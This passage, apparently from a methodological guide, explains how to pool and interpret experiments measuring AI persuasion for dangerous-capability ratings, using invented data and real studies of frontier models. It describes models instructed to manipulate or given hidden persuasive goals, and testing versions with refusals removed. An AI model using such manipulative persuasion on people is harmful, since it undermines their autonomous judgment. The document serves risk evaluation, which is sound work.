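| Keep the measured outcomes | 0.2 × 10 − 0.6 × 15 = −7 | Effect of giving this instruction to the model as released |
| Test a version without refusals | Requires another trial | Persuasion if someone removes the safeguards |

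Dropping conversations in which the model refused undermines the random assignment. In the conspiracy experiments, the model first read the participant's description of the theory, so whether it complied could depend on the participant. The people left in the analysis may therefore be easier or harder to persuade than those in the comparison group. For the GPT-4o experiments, Costello and colleagues reduced this problem by also checking how the model would have responded to the opposite instruction. They could then compare only conversations in which it would have complied with both instructions.

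Handling refusals differently can change a result by an order of magnitude. Costello and colleagues also measured people's willingness to post about the conspiracies on social media. In conversations where the model complied, arguing against a conspiracy changed that willingness about three times as much as arguing for one. When they also included people whose model had refused, the ratio was 28.

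Scoring refusals as zero keeps every participant in the analysis, but is accurate only if refusals leave opinions unchanged. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it failed to argue for the conspiracy in about 15% of conversations, and belief in the conspiracy fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. Using the measured outcomes instead avoids this assumption and is the right choice for judging the model as released.

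A dangerous-capability rating is usually meant to show what a model could do without its safeguards. Google defines its critical levels that way, and OpenAI's old framework called for testing the worst known version of a model. The developer should therefore test a version without refusals and report the released model's results separately. The two sets of results will be close for a model like GPT-4o, which complied 97% of the time, but could be far apart for one like GPT-5.2.

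Removing refusals may also change a model in other ways. The modified GPT-4o wrote about 820 words per conversation, compared with about 1,250 for the standard version. Its persuasive effect was no smaller, but an analyst should check that the modified model argues as well as the original on topics that neither model refuses.

### Allowing for topics that cannot be tested

Researchers still can't test the most extreme topics on people, even with a version of the model that doesn't refuse. Conspiracy theories are a partial substitute, but effects vary among them. The estimated gap in belief between people who heard the case for a theory and those who heard the case against it ranged from 18.3 points for an Area 51 cover-up to 38.7 for the claim that the 9/11 attacks were an "inside job". If the choice of conspiracy theory matters that much, the average effect across them is a poor guide to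 terrorist recruitment.

What the analyst can do is calculate how large the missing effects would have to be to change the rating. Suppose the invented population has three untestable topics in addition to the twelve tested ones. The twelve estimates add up to 12 points, so if the untested topics have an average effect of u, the mean of all fifteen is

(12 + 3u)/15.

The mean reaches a 5-point threshold only if u, the advantage over a skilled human writer on a topic most people find repugnant, is at least 21 points. That is about as large as the effects of Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4 in the conspiracy experiments, which had no human comparator and recruited people who were already unsure. An advantage that large seems unlikely, so the mean would probably stay below the threshold.

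The other quantities are much more sensitive to the untested topics. If the AI's advantage exceeds 5 points on all three, the share of topics above the threshold rises from 8% to 27%. If it is 10 points on each, the 90th percentile rises from 5 to 10. A developer that bases its rating on the worst topics therefore can't use the twelve tested topics alone to show that a model is below the threshold.

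## Deciding which results can be pooled

An average of topic estimates is meaningful only if the estimates measure the same kind of effect. The twelve invented results do, because every trial used the same 0–100 question and compared the AI with a human writer. Real results are often less uniform, and pooling them can produce an average that doesn't describe any actual situation.

### Effect scales

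The topic estimates so far have been differences in points. Analysts can also report a standardized difference, which is the difference in points divided by the standard deviation of people's answers. This lets them compare trials that used different questionnaires.

For yes-or-no outcomes, researchers often use odds ratios. The odds are the number of people who show the outcome divided by the number who don't. The odds ratio is the odds in the AI group divided by the odds in the comparator group, so a ratio of 1 means the odds are the same in both. Some reports instead give the AI's effect as a percentage of the human effect.

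These scales can rank the same topics differently. In this invented example, the shifts are relative to people who received no message.

| Topic | Shift in points, human and AI | Difference | Standard deviation | Standardized difference | AI as % of human effect | Supporters afterwards, human and AI | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear power | 10 and 15 | 5 | 25 | 0.20 | 150% | 50% and 58% | 1.4 |
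| Road charge | 6 and 10 | 4 | 16 | 0.25 | 167% | 50% and 57% | 1.3 |
| School uniforms | 1 and 3 | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | 300% | 90% and 94% | 1.7 |

Nuclear power has the largest effect in points, and the road charge has the largest in standard deviations. School uniforms has the smallest effect on both scales but the largest on the other two. Its odds ratio is high because nearly everyone already agrees. A rise in support from 90% to 94% raises the odds from 9 to 15.7, whereas a rise from 50% to 54% raises them only from 1 to 1.17.

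The AI's effect as a percentage of the human effect is the least reliable of these measures because it becomes unstable when the human effect is near zero. Suppose the true human effect on school uniforms is 1 point and the estimate has a standard error of 1.4 points. Estimates from −0.4 to 2.4 are then within one standard error of the true value. If the AI's effect stays at 3 points, the AI scores 125% when the human estimate is 2.4, 3,000% when it is 0.1 and −750% when it is −0.4. The difference between the two effects only ranges from 0.6 to 3.4 points.

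In OpenAI's voice study, for example, GPT-4o's audio clips had 78% of the human effect immediately and −61% of it a week later, but the difference between the AI and human effects hardly changed, from −1.7 to −1.9.

Turning a scale into a yes-or-no outcome can also change a ranking. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, four models argued for a $15 minimum wage to people who opposed it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 ranked first by the share of people it persuaded to support the wage (20 percentage points more than in the placebo group), but third by the average shift on a five-point scale. Neither ranking is firm, because the differences between the top three models could be due to chance.

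If every trial used the same question, the difference in points is usually the best measure, and the analyst can compare its average directly with a danger threshold in points. Standardized differences are useful when the questionnaires differ, but every trial's difference has to be divided by the same kind of standard deviation. In the earlier road-charge trial, a 4-point effect is 0.20 when divided by the standard deviation of people's shifts (20) and 0.13 when divided by that of their final answers (30). Analysts average odds ratios on a logarithmic scale so that a doubling and a halving cancel out.

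### Comparators

Trials that compare AI with campaign advertisements, human experts and static cards measure three different things, and an average over all three measures none of them. Comparison with an advertisement shows whether AI persuades better than what campaigns already use, and comparison with human experts shows whether it persuades better than the best people a campaign could hire. Comparison with static cards shows what a conversation adds to reading.

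Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, measured how much the human comparator matters. Their four experiments included 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people, who weren't told whether their partner was human. The first three experiments covered ten UK policy positions and measured agreement on a 0–100 scale. The effects below are relative to a chat with GPT-4o about a non-political topic.

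| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's advantage over them | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 132 random online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 | 6.7 to 9.7 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 | 4.1 to 7.1 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 | 4.3 to 7.5 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 to 6.1 |

The AI's estimated advantage is above the danger threshold of 5 points against online workers and below it against elite debaters. The four advantages average about 6 points, but that average depends on which kinds of people the researchers recruited.

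The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the ten issues by vote, researched them for about eight hours each and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, but the AI still beat them. When the researchers combined all the human persuaders from the first two experiments, the AI had an advantage on every issue, by 3.0 to 9.6 points. No individual persuader in those experiments had an estimated effect larger than the AI's.

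The debaters' gap also depends on which AI conversations they are compared with. It is 4.6 points when the comparison uses AI conversations from all three attitude experiments, but 6.0 points, above a 5-point threshold, when it uses only those from the debaters' own experiment. I trust the second figure more, because random assignment only guarantees that groups are alike within an experiment.

After losing to the AI, 43 of the debaters spent about eight hours with a coaching tool that showed them what the AI would have said in their place. The AI still led by 4.1 points. It normally wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters had written 54 words in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, it tied with the coached debaters (a difference of 0.0, with an interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The rating should use the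 normal version, since a campaign would have no reason to slow its chatbot down.

The fourth experiment measured how much of a £1 bonus people gave to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Pence and attitude points shouldn't be averaged together, and the researchers analysed this experiment separately. They describe the AI as more than three times as effective, but that ratio is imprecise because the canvassers' effect could plausibly be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The published intervals imply that the ratio's 95% interval is roughly 2 to 12. The estimated difference of 14.7 pence is much more precise, with an interval of 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

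Timing needs the same care as the comparator. In the attitude experiments, the AI's advantage over human persuaders fell from 5.6 points right after the conversations to 1.5 points when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. An average of the immediate and delayed results would not describe the advantage at either time.

The two-issue benchmark used campaign advertisements instead. On immigration, chatbots raised support by 20.3 percentage points, compared with 13.5 for a video advertisement. That gap doesn't isolate the effect of using an AI, because the advertisement lasted 43 seconds and a typical chatbot wrote about 600 words over a seven-turn conversation.

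On the minimum wage, a technical fault replaced the human-made advertisement with a blank page, so the researchers used the result for an advertisement from an earlier study. That advertisement had an effect of 9.7 points, which fell to 5.9 when the researchers gave more weight to earlier participants who resembled the new ones. The chatbots' effect was 13.6 points, so their advantage was 3.9 points without the reweighting and 7.7 with it. A comparison with an earlier study can be better than none, but the analyst should report both figures and keep such results separate from fully randomized comparisons.

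### Models and prompts

Averaging over models can hide effects that go in opposite directions. In the benchmark, some chatbots got a plain instruction to persuade and others got an information prompt, the instruction to use facts and evidence that had worked better in the 707-issue study. The benchmark's second experiment, in November 2025, gave these effects in percentage points:

| Model | Plain prompt | Information prompt | Change |
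| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 17.4 | 20.3 | +2.9 |
| Grok 4 | 10.4 | 13.7 | +3.3 |
| Gemini 3 | 15.9 | 13.6 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5 | 20.4 | 11.0 | −9.4 |
| Plain average of the four | 16.0 | 14.7 | −1.4 |

The prompt hardly changed the average effect, but it nearly halved GPT-5's. GPT-4.1 had also lost 4.4 points in the first experiment, so the drop for OpenAI's models is probably real. The gains for Claude and Grok are less certain because they were under 1 point in the first experiment.

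A developer rating GPT-5 would therefore learn little from the average over companies. Averaging the results from GPT-5's two prompts wouldn't help much either, because the average of 15.7 points understates the effect someone could get from the model with a plain instruction.

The second experiment also assigned each person a chatbot that argued against their existing view. On immigration, Claude Sonnet 4.5 moved 31.4% of opponents to support, relative to the placebo group, but only 7.1% of supporters away from it. The researchers' pooled estimate is 19.3 points, with an interval from −4.5 to 43.1, which includes zero even though both separate effects are clearly above it. The interval is wide because the two effects, which come from different groups of people, are so different. Reporting them separately is more informative.

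### Shared groups and repeated participants

Most averaging formulas assume that the chance errors in different estimates are unrelated. That assumption fails when estimates share a comparator group, as pairs of OpenAI's GPT-4o results probably did. For example, if four AI models each talk to 200 people and all four are compared with a single group of 200 people who read a human essay, any chance error in that group's result shifts all four estimates in the same direction.

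If everyone's shifts have the same standard deviation, the correlation between two such estimates is

n_A / (n_A + n_C),

where n_A is the size of each AI group and n_C is the size of the shared group. With 200 in each, it is 0.5. The benchmark had about 1,000 people per model and 2,000 in the placebo group for each issue, which gives about one third. The donation experiment had only 341 people in its control group, so its two effects, for the AI and the canvassers, have a correlation of almost 0.8.

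Ignoring the correlation makes an average look too precise. With a standard deviation of 20, each of the four invented estimates has a standard error of 2. If they were independent, their average would have a standard error of 2/√4 = 1. In fact, only the part of the error that comes from the AI groups shrinks:

standard error = √(20²/(4 × 200) + 20²/200) = √(0.5 + 2) = 1.58.

The formula for independent estimates overstates the standard error when one model is compared with another. Both models are measured against the same essay group, so that group's error cancels out, and the standard error of the difference is 2.0 rather than 2.8.

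Cochrane, which sets standards for reviews of medical research, warns that counting a group twice "increases precision spuriously". For trials with several groups, *Including variants on randomized trials* (Higgins, Eldridge and Li, 2024) recommends leaving out irrelevant groups and combining the rest into a single comparison. Another option is network meta-analysis, which fits all the comparisons in one model and accounts for the groups they share.

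Combining groups is simple, but it would also merge GPT-5's two prompts. An analyst with the individual responses can avoid that by fitting one regression with a separate effect for each AI group. An analyst with only published estimates can enter the shared variance, 20²/200 = 2 in the example, as the covariance between each pair of estimates.

People who take part several times create a similar problem. Suppose each participant discusses four topics, either all with the AI or all with a human, and any two shifts by the same person have a correlation of 0.2. The variance of a group's average shift is then 1 + 3 × 0.2 = 1.6 times what it would be if every conversation came from a different person, so the standard error is about 26% larger.

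The attitude experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues averaged about four conversations per participant. To account for this, their statistical model included a random intercept for each participant. It also included one for each persuader, because the 56 debaters held about 18 conversations apiece. Developers often forget to account for repeated persuaders. If a trial uses only one human essay per topic, its result may be peculiar to that essay.

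### DeepMind's nine studies

Domains and countries are harder to handle than shared groups, because no formula can determine whether health and finance belong in the same average. The broadest evidence comes from *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), which reports nine studies with 10,101 people: 3,590 in the UK, 3,749 in the US and 2,762 in India. The studies covered public policy, finance and health in each country.

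In the policy studies, people considered questions such as whether police should use live facial recognition. In the finance studies, they divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, and in the health studies they chose between two fictitious supplements. About a third of the participants read static cards that favoured one side. The others talked for at least five turns with Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side. In one version, the model had instructions to use manipulative tactics such as appeals to fear. In the other, it had a hidden goal but no such instructions, and was told not to deceive.

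The researchers tracked four outcomes: strengthening an existing view by moving at least halfway to the end of the scale, changing sides, taking a step in principle (such as signing a petition or asking to see an adviser), and committing part of a bonus payment. The table gives odds ratios relative to the cards, with an asterisk where the 95% interval excludes 1.

| Outcome | Instructions | Policy | Finance | Health |
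| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strengthened view | Manipulative | 1.46* | 4.76* | 1.04 |
| Strengthened view | Goal only | 1.39* | 3.53* | 0.73* |
| Changed sides | Manipulative | 2.10* | 3.44* | 1.42* |
| Changed sides | Goal only | 1.83* | 3.05* | 0.79 |
| Step in principle | Manipulative | 1.34* | 1.20 | 1.07 |
| Step in principle | Goal only | 1.25* | 1.16 | 1.05 |
| Committed money | Manipulative | 1.25 | 1.52* | 1.16 |
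| Committed money | Goal only | 1.25 | 1.38* | 1.02 |

The AI's advantage was generally largest in finance and smallest in health. In one health comparison, people who talked to the model when it was given only a goal were less likely to strengthen their view than people who saw the cards. The three odds ratios in the first row average about 1.9, which is too high for policy and health and far too low for finance.

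Part of the difference between domains comes from the cards. These are the shares of people who strengthened their view:

| Domain | Cards | AI, manipulative | AI, goal only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy | 47% | 56% | 55% |
| Finance | 17% | 49% | 42% |
| Health | 58% | 59% | 50% |

On this outcome, the AI had its lowest success rates in finance, but its odds ratio was highest there because the finance cards had so little effect. For changing sides, however, the AI's success rates were also highest in finance.

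Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the health cards may have been unusually convincing because they looked like reviews from a focus group. Participants also found the model less helpful and more repetitive on health. The studies can't separate these explanations, since the task, the cards and the model's behaviour all changed with the domain.

In DeepMind's announcement of the results, *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, King (2026) concludes that success in one domain doesn't predict success in another. Results from three domains are weak evidence for such a general claim, but they are enough to show that a developer shouldn't use a health result to reassure anyone about finance.

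Another question is whether to pool results from the two sets of instructions. In the policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of its replies when told to and in 8.8% when given only a goal. But the effects on people were similar, so averaging the two versions would lose little. It would lose more in health, where the manipulative version made people more likely to change sides than the cards did, while the estimate for the goal-only version was in the opposite direction.

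Country made a significant difference in all twelve tests, one for each outcome in each domain. Most of the differences were between India and the other two countries. For example, Indian participants were more likely to commit money in the policy and health studies. However, these tests combined the AI and card groups, so they show that behavior differed between countries, not that the AI's advantage over the cards did.

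Answering that second question requires testing whether the AI-minus-cards difference varies by country. A significant advantage in one country but not in another isn't enough, because the second sample may have been smaller or noisier. For the same reason, Cochrane requires a formal test to compare subgroups.

### Why adding up the tables can mislead

Akbulut and colleagues combined the participants from all three countries before they calculated the odds ratios. This is a simple way to get one result per domain. If the AI and card groups have the same mix of countries, combining them can't reverse a difference that every country shares, but it can if the mix differs. In this invented example, the AI changes more minds than the cards in both of its countries.

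| Country | Changed their minds after cards | Changed their minds after AI | AI's advantage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 180 of 300 (60%) | 70 of 100 (70%) | +10 points |
| B | 20 of 100 (20%) | 90 of 300 (30%) | +10 points |
| Sum | 200 of 400 (50%) | 160 of 400 (40%) | −10 points |

The sum makes the AI look worse because most of its participants are in country B, where people rarely change their minds. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. A stratified estimate avoids it by calculating the effect within each country first and then averaging the effects:

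(10 + 10)/2 = 10 points.

The same approach works for odds ratios. The Mantel–Haenszel method, a standard way to average them across groups, gives 1.6 in this example, while the summed row gives 0.67.

Random assignment within each trial doesn't prevent the problem. Rücker and Schumacher (2008), in *Simpson's paradox visualized*, examined 42 trials of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone. A meta-analysis that kept the trials separate found that the drug raised the odds of a heart attack by 43%. Adding up all the patients made the drug appear to lower the odds by 6%. Many of the trials had far more patients on the drug than in the control group, and those trials tended to have few heart attacks.

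Such reversals are uncommon. Rücker and Schumacher found a change of sign in 9 of 157 other meta-analyses, and none of the nine had a significant effect to begin with. DeepMind assigned about a third of participants to each condition, which makes a large imbalance unlikely. But there is little reason to skip a stratified estimate, since it takes almost no extra work.

Combining data can also change the odds ratio when the groups are balanced. Suppose the AI raises the share of people who change their minds from 20% to 50% in one country and from 50% to 80% in another. The odds ratio is 4 in both. With equal numbers in every group, the combined shares are 35% and 65%, and their odds ratio is 3.4. The difference is 30 percentage points in each country and in the combined data, which is another reason to report differences alongside odds ratios.

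### When to pool

Early critics of meta-analysis complained that it mixed apples and oranges. According to *When Does it Make Sense to Perform a Meta-Analysis*, the psychologist Robert Rosenthal replied that mixing them makes sense if the goal is a fruit salad. By that reasoning, trials that differ can be pooled, but only if someone wants to know the combined result.

Raters should pool persuasion results when a decision depends on their average, and otherwise report them separately. For example, a decision may depend on how much more persuasive the model is than a skilled writer, on average, across national policy issues. The twelve invented results can help answer that question if their topics represent such issues. No decision depends on the average of a policy opinion, a fund choice and a supplement preference, each measured against a different set of cards.

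Some cases will be close, such as whether to combine results from the UK and the US. Deeks, Higgins and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing data and undertaking meta-analyses*, advise repeating the analysis with the other choice to see whether the conclusion changes. If combining the two countries moves the model across the danger threshold, the people deciding on its release need to see both results.

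## Pooling topics with a random-effects model

An analyst has to choose a model of why topic results differ before pooling them. The two standard models both give the AI an average advantage of 1 point across the twelve invented results, but they lead to different conclusions about whether that advantage could be due to chance.

### One effect for every topic

The common-effect model assumes that the AI has exactly the same true advantage on every topic, so the estimates differ only by chance. With equal standard errors, the best estimate of that advantage is the plain average:

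(6 + 5 + 4 + 2 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 0 − 1 − 2 − 3 − 3)/12 = 12/12 = 1.0 point.

The average has a standard error of 2/√12 = 0.58, so it is 1.73 standard errors above zero. If the AI had no advantage, an average this high would occur about 4.2% of the time (p = 0.042), so the result passes a one-sided 5% test. The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.1 to 2.1 points.

The assumption is hard to believe, because an AI that beats a human writer by 1 point on road charges would also have to beat one by 1 point on abortion and on nuclear power. But Deeks and colleagues point out that the result of 1.0 can be interpreted without this assumption, as the average advantage on these twelve topics.

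### Effects that vary between topics

The random-effects model lets the true effect differ from topic to topic. It has two layers:

topic estimate = true effect on that topic + chance error

true effect on that topic = average over all such topics + that topic's own deviation.

The deviations have a standard deviation of τ, the between-topic spread, and the model usually assumes they follow a bell curve. If τ is zero, the two models are the same.

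To see whether the topics differ by more than chance would explain, analysts calculate a statistic called Cochran's Q. They take each estimate's distance from the average, square it, divide by the squared standard error and add up the results:

Q = (5² + 4² + 3² + 1² + 1² + 0² + 0² + 1² + 2² + 3² + 4² + 4²)/2² = 98/4 = 24.5.

If all twelve true effects were equal, Q would average 11, which is one less than the number of topics (the degrees of freedom). Q would reach 24.5 only about 1% of the time, so the AI's advantage probably varies between topics.

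The same sum of squares gives the size of the variation. The estimates have a variance of 98/11 = 8.91, of which chance error accounts for 2² = 4. The remainder is

τ² = 8.91 − 4 = 4.91, so τ = 2.2 points.

As a share of the total, this is I² = 4.91/8.91 = 55%.

The pooled average is still 1.0, but its standard error now includes the luck of which topics the developer happened to test:

standard error = √((4 + 4.91)/12) = 0.86.

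The interval needs one more adjustment because τ is only an estimate. The Hartung-Knapp method replaces the usual multiplier of 1.96 with 2.20, the t-distribution value for twelve topics. The 95% interval becomes 1.0 ± 2.20 × 0.86, or −0.9 to 2.9, and the one-sided p-value is about 0.135. When the standard errors are all equal, as here, the method gives the same answer as an ordinary t-test on the twelve estimates, so you can check it in a spreadsheet.

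### Why the two models disagree

The advantage is significant in one model (p = 0.042) but not in the other (p = 0.135) because the first tests for an advantage on these twelve topics only, while the second tests for one across the whole population of topics that they represent.

Variation between topics and studies can add a lot of uncertainty to a pooled estimate. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) combined two experiments with 3,208 participants. Among people who received no warning about AI, attitudes moved 8.4 points in the direction the AI argued for, with an interval from 0.5 to 16.3, which implies a standard error of about 4 points. If attitude changes have a standard deviation of 25 points, chance differences between individuals would produce a standard error of only about 1.25 points, even with only 400 people in that group.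 Most of the uncertainty must therefore come from differences between issues and studies, which the researchers describe as substantial.

Hackenburg and colleagues' main model for comparing AI with expert humans has a single AI effect for all issues, like the model in the petition study. Its intervals therefore describe the AI's advantage on the ten issues tested. Intervals for UK policy issues in general would probably be wider.

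Deeks and colleagues say that analysts should never use the Q test to decide whether to use random effects. One reason is that the test often misses real variation. With τ at 2.2 and standard errors of 2, a 5% test would detect the variation only 64% of the time with twelve topics, and 37% of the time with five. A developer that used random effects only when the test was significant would therefore often report a standard error that is too small. It is better to choose the model based on whether the rating is meant to cover topics outside the trial. Most ratings are, so they call for random effects.

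For the invented developer, the choice of model doesn't change a rating based on the average. Both intervals end far below the danger threshold of 5 points, so the average advantage is below the threshold whether or not it is above zero.

### The range for a new topic

The interval from −0.9 to 2.9 covers only the average. It is easy to misread as the range of effects across topics, which is much wider. A prediction interval gives the range in which the true effect on a new, similar topic is expected to fall. It combines the between-topic spread with the uncertainty about the average:

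1.0 ± 2.23 × √(4.91 + 0.86²) = −4.3 to 6.3 points.

The multiplier of 2.23 comes from a t-distribution with ten degrees of freedom, two fewer than the number of topics. Deeks and colleagues now use eleven degrees of freedom, which gives an interval of −4.2 to 6.2.

So on the next topic, the AI might do much worse than a human writer or cross the 5-point danger threshold. Under the same model, a new topic's true effect has about a 6% chance of exceeding that threshold. This figure also estimates the share of topics above the threshold, which is one quantity a rating could use.

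With a thousand topics of the same kind, the confidence interval would shrink to about 0.2 points on either side of the average. The prediction interval would still run from about −3.3 to 5.3, because the true effect varies from topic to topic.

Averages that look conclusive pose the same problem in medical research. *Prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis based on confidence distributions and Edgington's method* (Kronthaler and Held, 2025) cites an earlier survey of Cochrane reviews. Among random-effects analyses whose confidence interval excluded zero, about 70% had a prediction interval that included no effect or an effect in the opposite direction, and 20% had one that included an opposite effect at least as large as the average.

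The standard formula also makes the interval symmetric around the average, which is questionable for persuasion because an AI might have a small advantage on most topics and a very large one on a few. Kronthaler and Held developed a method that lets the interval extend further on one side when the estimates are lopsided. With only a dozen topics, though, it is hard to tell a lopsided distribution from a symmetric one with a few estimates that are large by chance.

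These are the results so far for the twelve invented topics:

| Result | Value | Question it answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled average | 1.0 point | How large is the AI's advantage on average? |
| Common-effect p-value | 0.042 | Could the average advantage on these twelve topics be due to chance? |
| Random-effects p-value | 0.135 | Could the AI have no average advantage across all such topics? |
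| Random-effects 95% interval | −0.9 to 2.9 | Where might the average across all such topics lie? |
| Q test | p = 0.01 | Could chance alone explain the differences between topics? |
| τ | 2.2 points | How much does the true effect vary between topics? |
| I² | 55% | What share of the observed variation is not chance error? |
| 95% prediction interval | −4.3 to 6.3 | Where might the true effect on a new, similar topic lie? |

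### Formulas for unequal standard errors

In real trials, some topics have more participants or less variable answers than others, so both models use weighted averages. Here yⱼ is the estimate on topic j, SEⱼ is its standard error, J is the number of topics, and Σ means a sum over all topics.

| | Common-effect model | Random-effects model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weight of topic j | wⱼ = 1/SEⱼ² | vⱼ = 1/(SEⱼ² + τ²) |
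| Pooled average | m = Σwⱼyⱼ / Σwⱼ | M = Σvⱼyⱼ / Σvⱼ |
| Standard error | 1/√(Σwⱼ) | 1/√(Σvⱼ) |

The analyst starts with the common-effect column and uses it to calculate

Q = Σwⱼ(yⱼ − m)²

I² = (Q − (J − 1)) / Q

τ² = (Q − (J − 1)) / (Σwⱼ − Σwⱼ²/Σwⱼ),

setting I² and τ² to zero if they come out negative. This τ² goes into the random-effects weights. The Hartung-Knapp method keeps the average M but replaces its standard error with

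√( Σvⱼ(yⱼ − M)² / ((J − 1) × Σvⱼ) )

and uses a t-distribution with J − 1 degrees of freedom. The prediction interval is M ± t × √(τ² + SE²), where SE is the standard error of M. The Q-based I² above is the traditional version. With other estimates of τ², analysts use τ²/(τ² + s²), where s² is a typical squared standard error.

The choice of weights can change the pooled average a great deal. Suppose the invented developer had recruited four times as many people for the referendum topic, where the AI's advantage is 6 points. The AI would be no more persuasive, but the standard error for that topic would be 1 instead of 2. In the common-effect model, the referendum would then have 27% of the total weight, and the pooled average would double to 2.0 points, with a standard error of 0.52. In the random-effects model, it would have only 11% of the weight, and the average would be 1.1 points, with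 a Hartung-Knapp standard error of 0.88.

Random-effects weights are more even than fixed-effect weights because a very precise result on one topic reveals little about the others. Neither set of weights reflects how much harm persuasion could do on each topic. If the rating is meant to use a harm-weighted mean, the analyst has to set the harm weights separately.

### Why I² is not a measure of danger

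I² is popular because it is a percentage and looks easy to interpret. It describes how large the variation in the AI's true effects is compared with the chance error, so an I² of 55% does not necessarily mean that the effects vary a lot. Bigger trials reduce the chance error and so raise I², even if the true effects stay the same.

| Participants per topic | Standard error | τ | I² |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
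| A quarter as many | 4 | 2.2 | 23% |
| As in the invented set | 2 | 2.2 | 55% |
| Four times as many | 1 | 2.2 | 83% |

I² doesn't depend on the average effect. If the AI's advantage were 20 points larger on every topic, the AI would be far above the danger threshold, but I² would still be 55%. I² also doesn't measure how many points the effects differ by. If every estimate and standard error were a tenth as large, I² would be the same, although the true effects would vary only a tenth as much.

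Julian Higgins, who helped introduce I² in 2002, has since objected to how people use it. *Reflections on the I-squared index for measuring inconsistency in meta-analysis* (Higgins and López-López, 2025) explains that I² measures how inconsistent the results are with one another, given their precision. The usual labels of low, moderate and high for 25%, 50% and 75% were tentative suggestions for clinical trials. *From Five‐Number Summary to Absolute Heterogeneity* adds that no theory justifies using a fixed cutoff such as 50% to choose a model.

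Different definitions of I² can give different values for the same data. Higgins and López-López applied several definitions to 13 trials of a tuberculosis vaccine and got values from 47% to 94%. For 19 studies of how teachers' expectations affect pupils' IQ scores, the values ranged from 10% to 76%.

For a persuasion rating, τ and the prediction interval are more useful because they are in points, the same unit as the danger threshold. Higgins and López-López also recommend them for describing how much effects vary. However, only about 26% of the meta-analyses sampled in *What can we learn from 1,000 meta-analyses across 10 different disciplines?* report τ or τ².

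### Estimating τ from few topics

In the invented example, τ is 2.2 points, but twelve topics are too few to estimate it well. One way to find its margin of error is the Q-profile method, which keeps every value of τ that is compatible with the observed variation. Here, those are the values for which 98/(4 + τ²) lies between 3.8 and 21.9, the central 95% range of a chi-squared distribution with eleven degrees of freedom. They run from 0.7 to 4.7 points, and the corresponding range for I² is 11% to 84%.

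If the average is 1 point and τ is 0.7, the low end of that range, about 95% of topics have true effects between −0.3 and 2.3 points, and almost none are above the threshold. If τ is 4.7, the high end, about 95% of topics have true effects between −8.1 and 10.1 points, and about one in five is above the threshold.

The subtraction used above is the DerSimonian–Laird method, one of several ways to estimate τ. It is simple but performs worse than some newer methods when the standard errors differ. Cochrane recommends restricted maximum likelihood (REML), which finds the τ that best fits the observed estimates while accounting for the average also being an estimate. The Paule–Mandel method is another good option. All three give 2.2 for the invented set because its standard errors are equal. According to Deeks and colleagues, the choice of method can substantially change the estimate of τ in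 real reviews but seldom changes the average much.

A better estimate of τ doesn't fix overconfident intervals. In *Frequentist prediction intervals for random-effects meta-analysis via confidence-distribution propagation*, Noma and Schwarzer (2026) simulated 5,000 meta-analyses for each of many scenarios with between 4 and 20 studies. When there were few studies, ordinary confidence intervals for the average missed the true value too often, whichever of the three methods was used to estimate τ. Hartung-Knapp intervals contained the true value close to 95% of the time.

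Standard prediction intervals were also too narrow, especially with five studies, because their formula treats the estimate of τ as nearly certain. Noma and Schwarzer's alternative repeatedly draws a plausible τ, then a plausible average given that τ, and then a new effect. For the invented set, it gives an interval of about −4.7 to 6.7, slightly wider than the standard formula's −4.3 to 6.3.

The Hartung-Knapp method can understate the standard error when the estimates happen to be close together. If the twelve estimates had a standard deviation of only 1 point, the standard error would be 1/√12 = 0.29, half of what chance error alone should produce. Cochrane therefore recommends the ordinary interval when the estimate of τ is zero.

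With only two estimates, the Hartung-Knapp interval can be too wide to be useful, because two estimates are too few to show how much effects vary. When the benchmark of frontier models pooled Claude Sonnet 4.5's effects on opponents and supporters of immigration, its interval of −4.5 to 43.1 percentage points matched the ordinary multiplier of 1.96. Hartung-Knapp would use 12.7, which gives an interval from −135 to 174, even though an effect can't exceed 100 points in either direction.

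### Bayesian hierarchical models

A Bayesian hierarchical model has the same two layers as the random-effects model, but the analyst also specifies a prior, a probability distribution for the values of τ that seem plausible before the trial. Updating the prior with the trial data gives a full range of plausible values for τ, and the model's predictions for new topics account for that range. The model also improves the estimate for each tested topic by shrinking it toward the average across topics, which matters most for the highest results.

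The drawback is that the prior can influence the answer when there are few topics. The table applies two priors to the invented results. Under the flat prior, all values of τ are equally plausible. Under the sceptical prior, topics probably differ little, with a 68% chance that τ is below 1 point and a 95% chance that it is below 2. All values of the average are equally plausible under both priors.

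| Prior for τ | Median estimate of τ | 95% interval for a new topic | Chance that a new topic is above 5 points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flat | 2.4 | −4.9 to 6.9 | 7% |
| Sceptical | 1.3 | −2.3 to 4.3 | 1% |

The interval includes effects above the danger threshold with the flat prior but not with the sceptical prior. A developer that wanted a reassuring rating could get one by choosing the sceptical prior after seeing the data.

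This is a good reason to fix the prior in advance, but not to avoid Bayesian models. If a developer has tested earlier models on dozens of topics with the same design, those results are evidence about τ and a sensible basis for the prior. Without such evidence, the developer should report results with at least two priors. Noma and Schwarzer caution that, depending on the prior, Bayesian prediction intervals in small meta-analyses may contain the true effect less often than they should.

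### The 2025 meta-analysis of AI and human persuasion

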